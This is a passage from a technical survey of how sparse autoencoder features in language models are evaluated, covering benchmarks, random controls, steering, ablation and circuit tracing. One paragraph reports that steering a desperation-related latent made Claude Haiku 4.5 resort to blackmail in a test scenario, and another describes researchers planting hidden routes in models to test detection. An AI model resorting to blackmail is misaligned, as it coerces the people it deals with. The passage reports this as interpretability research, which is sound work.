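Researchers can avoid assuming that activations are sums of directions by studying real networks whose correct features are partly known. A network that predicts the next move in chess or Othello needs to keep track of the board, and researchers can work out the position from the moves. They can then check, for example, whether some latent is active exactly when there is a knight on f3. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE latents with individual facts about the board and with simple strategic configurations.

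People chose those facts, however, and the network may use different ones. An Othello network might record whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A test based on colour would then wrongly fail an SAE that found the feature the network uses.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) raised this concern and ran the test on ordinary language instead. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this and found that they mainly pass on the repeated name, which the model has to rule out, and its position. Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once,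 the name that appears twice, and which comes first.

They then built a dictionary with labels. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation should then be approximately

overall average + single name + repeated name + order

where each of the last three terms is the direction for that sentence's value. To change the model's record of the single name from Mary to Mike, a researcher subtracts one direction and adds another.

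This supervised dictionary sets a standard for SAEs, which can meet it without containing the same directions. One test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures whether the model still prefers the right name. In the intact model, the right name's score is about 3.3 higher than the other name's on average, which corresponds to a probability about 27 times as high. Another test keeps the reconstruction error but replaces the reconstruction with the average activation. If the model can still do the task, the dictionary has missed something important. Further tests edit the attributes by changing a few latents, and check whether the latents' descriptions match their effects.

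Makelov and colleagues found latents with clear meanings for the task, both in SAEs trained on these sentences and in SAEs trained on general web text. Newer designs such as Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary at separating and editing the attributes, at least when trained on the task's sentences. These results are more encouraging than most of those on artificial data, but the sentences follow a fixed pattern and differ mainly in three attributes. This makes the task easier than handling general text, where an SAE has to divide its latents among everything the model represents.

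The choice of attributes also mattered a great deal, and Makelov and colleagues could rely on a detailed earlier study of how GPT-2 Small does this task. No such study exists for most of what a language model does. Even here, the SAEs tended to split what seemed to be a single concept into many latents. They also tended to favour features with large values, so a weak feature can be easy to miss even if it is common.

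## Feature descriptions and benchmark scores, tested against random controls

Researchers can seldom check a language model's SAE against known features, so they rely on indirect measures. The most common is how well a written description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. Other measures score how well the latents perform in small standardised tasks. Researchers have often taken high scores as a sign that an SAE found real features. Several teams have tested this assumption by checking whether SAEs with random parts, or SAEs trained on random networks, score much lower.

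### Writing and scoring a description

A language model usually writes a latent's description from passages that activate it, and researchers then test the description on other passages. In the older method, which Cui and colleagues describe in detail, researchers record a latent's values on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a description from five of the 20 fragments with the highest values. GPT-3.5 then uses only this description to predict the value at every token of ten other fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

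Newer methods are cheaper because they use yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model predicts whether any token in a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used 100 passages for each test, half of which activated the latent. Describing and scoring 540 latents this way cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

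Some papers report the share of correct answers, while others report the AUROC, the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random inactive one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

A description's score depends heavily on the choice of inactive passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a latent whose three strongest examples all activate it on the word "small". The language model described it as responding to adjectives of size, or to things described by their size. Few random passages mention size, so this description could score well even if the latent ignores every size word except "small". Testing the description on a passage about a large dog would reveal the mistake.

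Hard negatives are passages that fit a plausible but wrong description of a latent. Delisle and Tan look for them automatically by choosing passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as weak evidence if it only fits selected examples, moderate evidence if it predicts activity on unseen passages, and stronger evidence if it also passes tests on hard negatives.

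The usual test can also miss that a description is too broad, even when the description fits every activating passage. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checks for this by generating new passages that match a description and seeing whether they activate the latent. Eight latents had description scores above 0.9, but none of their new passages activated them. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the latent. Low scores can also be wrong. The paper found latents with description scores of 0.6 or less that responded reliably to new passages and looked meaningful on inspection.

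*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids descriptions by using intruder tests like those researchers used to compare VPD with transcoders. The tests measure whether the passages that activate a latent have something in common, but not whether anyone can say what it is.

### Tests with people

The 2023 ratings that favoured latents over neurons came from one author. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three larger experiments on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16, which recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the practice and attention checks.

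Each participant did 40 trials, either with neurons or with directions from a learned dictionary. Each trial showed nine images on the right that strongly activated one unit (a neuron or direction) and nine on the left that did not. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time. The experiments covered 80 units per network, with ten versions of the trial for each unit.

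The first experiment was flawed because a participant shown only fish on the right and dogs on the left could pick the fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales, fins or water. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose images for the left side from the same categories as those on the right, or from related ones.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
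|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In the second experiment, participants made about 37% fewer mistakes with dictionary directions than with neurons. Accuracy with dictionary directions also rose in deeper layers, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not significant. Although the dictionary directions were clearer to participants, the networks' outputs were about as sensitive to them as to the neurons.

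These experiments are good evidence that people can find clearer patterns in combinations of neurons than in single neurons, but they did not test SAEs. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and used matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. That direction probably captures the most common pattern among the images that activate the neuron, so the results don't show how clear a typical latent would be in a dictionary of thousands for the whole layer. The images participants saw were also among those that activated the unit most, so the experiments didn't test its weaker activations.

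Some human evidence supports SAE descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used descriptions of latents to predict which passages would activate them. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, with an AUROC of 0.92. But the latents came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result supports only the best descriptions.

### What SAEBench measures

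*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures in one public benchmark and applies them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It has become the standard way to compare SAEs.

| Measure | What the test does | What a good SAE should do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with their reconstructions | Preserve the model's predictions |
| Description accuracy | Has a language model predict activity from a description | Have latents that are easy to describe |
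| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier on the one, two or five latents that best separate two kinds of text | Represent a concept such as "French" with very few latents |
| Absorption | Measures how much first-letter information is in the wrong latents | Keep it in the main latents for that letter |
| RAVEL | Copies some latent values from one name to another | Change one fact about the name and leave others alone |
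| Unlearning | Sets latents that respond to dangerous biology to negative values | Remove that knowledge and keep the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes latents for an irrelevant attribute from a biased classifier | Make the classifier less biased |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes latents for one category | Damage only the classifier for that category |

In a RAVEL test, a researcher copies latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A separate training step determines which latents to copy. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others.

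SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data. For example, if the data contain only male professors and female nurses, the classifier can use gender to identify the profession. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures accuracy on balanced data. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate and one trained on balanced data is 90% accurate, a removal that raises the biased classifier to 75% closes half the gap and scores 0.5. TPP removes the latents associated with one category, then subtracts the average accuracy drop in the other categories' classifiers from the drop in that category's classifier.

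Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and description accuracy, but it made absorption and SCR worse for most designs. The best L0 depended on the measure, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the measures into a single score.

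The scores are meaningful only against a baseline. The description test uses 14 passages per latent, ten random and four activating. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge who always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. In one of Chanin's tests, a trained SAE scored 0.79 and one with random weights scored 0.69. A score of 0.79 is therefore much less impressive than it would be on a test with equal numbers of activating and inactive passages.

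### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn all its parts to score well. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one part fixed at, or kept close to, random values. In the first version, the decoder directions never changed. In the second, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions stayed fixed, so adjusting a latent's threshold was the only way training could change when that latent became active.

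The table shows the average of three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept, and editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

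Korznikov and colleagues also report description accuracies of 0.87 for a partly random SAE and 0.90 for a trained one, where guessing would score 0.5. In their summary, partly random SAEs score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. But these figures come from more than one partly random SAE. The one that nearly matched the trained SAE on probing did much worse on editing, and the one that matched it on editing did worse on probing. Across three settings (two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B), trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

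The SAE whose decoder is kept near its random starting point is also less random than that description suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature. Training can therefore align a direction with a feature far more than chance would, even without a close match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the directions have almost no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature, but their calculation is for an exact match. Their result doesn't depend entirely on the loose limit, though. When they required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to it, the editing score was still 0.68.

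The differences are also small because some of the measures don't depend on the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that latent 5, for example, might have the direction that belonged to latent 80. Accuracy with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, and description accuracy stayed at 0.790, because both measures depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. But the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

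A random encoder is the more relevant control for probing and descriptions, and it did worse than the trained SAE. Its probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. Karvonen and colleagues got about the same score as the random encoder, 0.65, by using single entries of the residual stream instead of latents. Only about 30% of the random encoder's latents had description scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some of the random encoder's latents still had good descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a meaningful group of words by chance.

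The editing results are harder to dismiss, because editing does use the decoder. This may be because the training step that chooses which latents to copy finds a useful combination among tens of thousands of poorly matched directions. If so, a high score reflects the whole set of latents and doesn't show that any single one represents "country". The results from later layers add little. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the partly random ones 0.49 to 0.51, while an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every fact and change none.

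Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the partly random versions and report the difference on each measure. Chanin's results show that the measures are somewhat informative, since an SAE with entirely random weights scored lower than a trained one with a similar L0 on all six measures in the audit. The random SAE still reached an accuracy of 0.74 with five latents, which someone without a baseline could mistake for modest success.

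### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model but trained the SAEs as usual. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the same models before training. They also made versions with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another control, they fed the trained model a new random noise vector each time a token appeared. They trained TopK SAEs on all of these and used fuzzing to score descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE.

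For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored nearly the same, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models. This fits the earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random transformer can still produce latents that are easy to describe because its input is ordinary text. The residual stream at each position starts with the token's own vector, which is the same every time the token appears. Random layers disturb this information but don't necessarily destroy it. In an untrained model, for example, one latent responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Scores fall sharply in the noise control because it removes this consistency.

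Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it stayed low. The trained model also had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average description score does not reflect this difference between the trained and random models, because a latent for a single word can score as high as one for an abstract idea.

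A good description therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute the property described. Heap and colleagues stress that the results don't rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones. They cite an earlier study of chess in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one.

Partly random SAEs test whether a score depends on what the SAE has learned, and random transformers test whether it depends on what the language model has learned. A latent for "papers" in a random transformer may accurately describe that network, which does carry information about the word, but it is not evidence of a learned computation.

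### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

In May 2026, Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, published an audit of six measures, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. In the first test, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, then used the variation to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a real difference with 95% confidence.

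| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Description accuracy | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds apply most directly to the SAE that Chanin tested, but they also help interpret the frozen-decoder result. The probing scores of a trained SAE and one with a random decoder differ by 0.03, which is below the threshold for a single comparison on the five datasets. The two may look alike partly because the measure is too noisy to separate them.

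The second test followed SAEs during training. A useful measure should generally improve as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP got worse when the tests removed 500 latents. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents. Anyone relying on these scores might conclude that a less trained SAE was better.

Researchers usually want to compare similar SAEs, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, varying only the number of nested dictionaries. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four versions. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test with one and five latents. On several of the remaining scores, including standard sparse probing with one latent, a different version scored best in each set of runs. The average rank correlation between measures was also only 0.08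 for these SAEs, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed more.

Consistent scores could measure the wrong thing, so the last test used artificial activations with known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and added a perfect one, built from the true directions and values of 4,096 features. The perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true features, so better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP had almost no correlation at its standard setting. For sparse probing with one latent, the correlation was 0.70 when the SAE was large enough to have a latent for the feature. This test could not check description accuracy or RAVEL because both need real language.

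Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. This weakens one of SAEBench's main findings, because they are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The other three are RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. The audit did not cover absorption.

The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure in the audit, which Chanin credits to the larger number of datasets and more careful classifier training. But probing scores can saturate. On the artificial data, classifiers using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The audit relied mainly on one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and one kind of artificial data, so the measures may rank differently elsewhere.

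## Changing a feature and watching the output

Descriptions and most benchmark scores depend on when a latent is active. To find out what the latent causes, researchers change its value while the network runs and watch the output. A different output shows that the edit had an effect, but researchers need further tests to show that the unedited network uses the latent in the same way.

### Removing or strengthening one latent

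Ablation usually sets a latent's value to zero, and steering raises it. If latent i has the value zᵢ and the direction dᵢ, either edit changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ′ is the new value. This is the single-latent form of x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z), the edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend because it keeps the reconstruction error. In ablation, zᵢ′ is zero, so the edit subtracts zᵢdᵢ. In steering, researchers often choose the increase relative to the latent's highest value on ordinary text. With a maximum of 8 and a steering factor of 0.5, for example, they would add 4dᵢ.

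Deleting the error could exaggerate the latent's effect. Suppose the intact model scores the right answer 3.0 higher than the next-best answer. Replacing the activation with the full reconstruction reduces this lead to 2.2, and removing latent 5 from the reconstruction reduces it to 2.0. Of the total drop of 1.0, 0.8 comes from deleting the error and only 0.2 from removing latent 5.

Another solution is to leave the error out of both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the reconstruction with and without the latent, which gives the correct figure of 0.2 in this example. But later layers are non-linear, so leaving out the error may change the latent's effect.

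Keeping the error has a disadvantage too, because the error can contain part of the feature. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the latents for features 1 and 2 had only half the correct values when both features were present at full strength. Ablating latent 2 would remove half of feature 2 and leave the other half in the error, so the test would underestimate how much the network relies on feature 2.

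In the best-known example of steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a version steered this way for a day. This showed that a latent found without labels can have a strong and recognisable effect. But the researchers picked this latent by hand and set it far above its normal range, so the result doesn't show what the latent does in ordinary text.

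### Similar descriptions, different effects

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two latents, A and B, that are active on the same token when a model answers the question "What is the color of grass?" Both respond most strongly to computer code that mentions green, and both directly raise the scores of words for green. But inhibiting latent B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting latent A does not change it.

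The difference arises because the two latents influence different latents in later layers. Latent A mostly affects latents for hexadecimal colour codes such as #6dbe5b. Latent B affects latents for colour names, including one that makes the model output "green". Inhibiting latent A did change the output on a different question, in which the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

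The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 would mean it always ranked the right latent first, and random rankings would average 0.5.

Opus scored 0.446 (lower is better) when it saw the texts that activate each latent and the tokens the latent directly promotes. This was little better than guessing, but the team had deliberately chosen latents that this information doesn't separate well. Adding each latent's strongest downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. In a group of four, that improvement would move the right latent up by about a quarter of a place on average, and ten groups are too few to measure it precisely.

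Anthropic also applied the method to several latents related to desperation. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it would normally refuse, but strengthening the others did not. That latent was the only one whose downstream connections suggested it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared readability and steering on a larger scale. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs, six levels of sparsity and three models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity, then steered with 100 latents from each SAE. A language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The steering score is the harmonic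 mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

The rank correlation between an SAE's description score and its steering score was 0.298, meaning that the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its top next token. Using these latents at least doubled the average steering score in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. But the correlation between steering and description scores fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

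Some of the improvement may come from trying several sets of latents for each SAE and keeping the best. The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether well-described latents steer better than poorly described ones in the same dictionary. A likely reason for the weak correlation is that a description usually covers what activates a latent, while steering depends on how the latent affects later layers.

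Removing a more active latent tends to change the model's predictions more. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.896 between a latent's value and the change in predictions, across 303 ablations in the small model Pythia-410M. This is partly because removing a latent with a higher value changes the activation more. The correlation doesn't show which answers will change.

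### Latents that predict mistakes

A latent that is active mainly when a model answers incorrectly may or may not cause the mistakes. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using eight multiple-choice datasets and two Gemma 3 models. Classifiers that used latents from the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.715. But many latents also tracked the letter of the correct answer, the order of the options or the format of the prompt. The team filtered out the worst of these and chose 55 of the remaining latents for its main tests.

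The team set each latent to zero or to its average, or raised it, and measured the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Edits to the question or the options changed this gap by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active latents. But answers rarely changed. In 41,280 edits, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The direction of the effect was also unstable when the team changed the prompt format or reordered the options.

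Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, which has no such filter. At the last token, its latents changed the gap by 1.76, more than ten times as much as the filtered latents did, but they didn't correct significantly more answers. Of the latents it relied on, 95.5% failed the filter. These latents predicted errors and strongly affected the scores, but there was little reason to think they represented the cause of the errors.

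### One latent in many contexts

A latent can matter to a task without having the same effect every time. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of random trigger words, and the model must find the triggers in a new list and give the right label. On examples the model had answered correctly, removing nine latents of a TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

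The team then removed one latent at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed. Each edit subtracts the same direction, but later layers can turn it into different changes in the output. For latents chosen on four tasks, including copying and applying invented rules, the effects consistently pointed the same way in only 3 of 239 cases. This makes sense because the same latent may help the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

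Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had more regular effects. Depending on the SAE design, the effects of 14% to 36% of them lay at least roughly within a few directions. But only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data had effects in one consistent direction. The study covers one layer of one model, and many latents fit none of the patterns tested. Even so, a steering result from one prompt is weak evidence of what the same latent will do on another prompt.

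### The right answer by the wrong route

An edit can also produce the predicted answer through a route the network doesn't normally use, as in the earlier three-number example about film reviews. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes little.

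Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used an optimiser to search the block's 3,072 neurons for a direction carrying this information. They copied the component along that direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, then measured how much the right name's lead shrank. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8. In the table, a figure above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

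| What they copied | Lead lost, MLP block | Lead lost, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The component along the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three results for the residual stream are similar, which suggests that the model uses that direction. In the MLP block, however, copying one direction had a large effect, while copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. The cause is the same as in the three-number example. The block's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions, and the two sentences differ along some of these. The optimiser mixed one of these discarded directions with a dormant direction. The dormant direction can change the answer, but its value is normally nearly the same in both sentences.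 Copying the mixture changed that value, which changed the answer.

The team could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. An SAE latent could mix directions in the same way, although ordinary SAE training, unlike this optimiser, doesn't search for directions that change the answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction between misleading and faithful directions is artificial in their three-number network, where a change of coordinates turns the misleading direction into the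 faithful one. In GPT-2, such a change would have to mix the MLP block's neurons with the residual stream, a separate part of the model.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how researchers could detect such cases. The routes are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't affect the models' normal answers, but an edit can activate them. Switching the routes off shows which edits depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of planted route, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successful edits on this task worked mainly through the hidden route.

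On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an edited activation is from normal ones did worse than chance at detecting such cases. The edits that worked through hidden routes tended to stay closer to normal activations than the other edits did, perhaps because a small edit can change the answer through a hidden route.

Because Liu and Chen built these routes, the results don't show how often similar ones occur naturally. In unmodified models, they kept later neurons within their usual ranges and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on unusual neuron values. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. When the optimiser had to avoid the main directions the model normally uses, the test flagged about 30% of successful edits.

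The test detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. On these tasks, standard edits therefore seldom seem to work through a wrong route that pushes individual neurons out of range, but nobody knows how often they work through one that only produces unusual combinations.

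### Backup routes

Ablation can also make a feature look unimportant when the network does use it. Suppose two latents both represent the name Mary, and a later neuron has the value 1 if either is active. Removing just one latent leaves the neuron at 1, so ablating each separately would make both look unimportant. Removing both together would show that the model depends on them. Makelov and colleagues also cite work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component is removed.

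Cho, Wu and colleagues (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, 2026) studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is clear which output score to watch. Ablating these latents significantly lowered the word's score in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE.

With SAEs from a collection called LlamaScope, however, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. If it had been the tenth most likely token, it would end up no lower than twentieth. The damage was more lasting with two other kinds of SAE. Whether a feature seems necessary can therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the language model. Removing related latents together, as Hoang and colleagues did, reduces the risk of missing a feature that has a backup, but it doesn't show which of the latents the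 model needs.

### Controls for a causal claim

Large edits often change the output whatever their direction, so researchers need to compare a latent with random latents or directions that change the activation by the same amount. The random latents in the multiple-choice study were not exactly matched for size. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits, the chosen latents still had larger effects than random ones on the answer options, but no longer on the question. At the last token of the prompt, the random latents had larger effects even before this adjustment.

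Replacement values should also be ones that occur naturally. Zero is unusual for a latent that is nearly always active, and ten times the maximum never occurs. Copying a value from another input is safer but can still create an unnatural combination, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple case. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. Such combinations can arise even when the reconstruction error is kept.

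Researchers also need to measure off-target effects, because an edit that damages the whole model will lower accuracy on the target task too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares the drop in the intended feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs in a toy network. RAVEL, described earlier, includes a similar check for language models.

These comparisons might not have exposed the wrong route through GPT-2's MLP block, because the misleading direction had been chosen for its effect on the answer and would probably have beaten a random one. Two other tests exposed it: removing the part of the direction that the output matrix discards, and copying the whole activation. A claim about how the unedited model works needs tests like these as well. Liu and Chen note that an edit that works through an unusual route may be acceptable to someone who only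 wants to control the output.

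## Tracing an output through a chain of features

Changing a single latent can show that it affects an output, but not what activated the latent or how its effect reached the output. To find these steps, researchers look for a circuit, a set of latents and the connections through which they influence one another and the output.

### Circuits of SAE latents

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small model, and built circuits from their features. It mostly studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The teacher", and "are" to "is" after "The teachers".

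Their output measure, m, is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To find out how much a latent matters, one could run the model on "The teacher", replace the latent's value with its value on "The teachers", and record the change in m. This change is the latent's indirect effect. Testing every latent this way would take too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects:

estimated effect = (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher")

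If a latent falls from 3 to 0 between the two sentences, and m rises by 0.4 for each unit the latent loses, the estimated effect on m is an increase of 1.2. Using a single slope made the estimates too low in the earliest layers, so the team averaged the slopes at ten points between the two values.

The latents with the largest effects become the nodes of the circuit, and a similar estimate selects the connections between them. The SAEs' reconstruction errors, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, can also be nodes. Leaving them out would hide how much of the behaviour the latents don't explain.

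Two measures show how well a circuit C accounts for what the whole model M does:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average result when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value, and m(∅) is the result when all nodes are. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores 3, the circuit alone 2.5, the model without the circuit 0.75, and the model with every node at its average 0.5. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5), or 0.8, and completeness is (0.75 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5), or 0.1.

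Both measures are necessary because of the backup routes described earlier. A circuit containing only one of two sufficient routes has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1. Faithfulness in this sense compares only outputs, so a high score doesn't show that the circuit computes them the same way the model does.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half required about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the SAEs, because a single error node contains a whole vector, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The "neurons" also included coordinates of the blocks' outputs, which have no non-linear function of their own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 200 true MLP neurons for the same task in a larger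 model. Marks and colleagues also left the earliest layers intact when they measured faithfulness, because nodes there tend to respond to particular words.

One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer word "managers". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundaries of the clause after the subject and help carry the subject's number past that clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. To keep the circuit small enough to label by hand, the team limited it to 86 nodes, which gave it a faithfulness of only 0.21.

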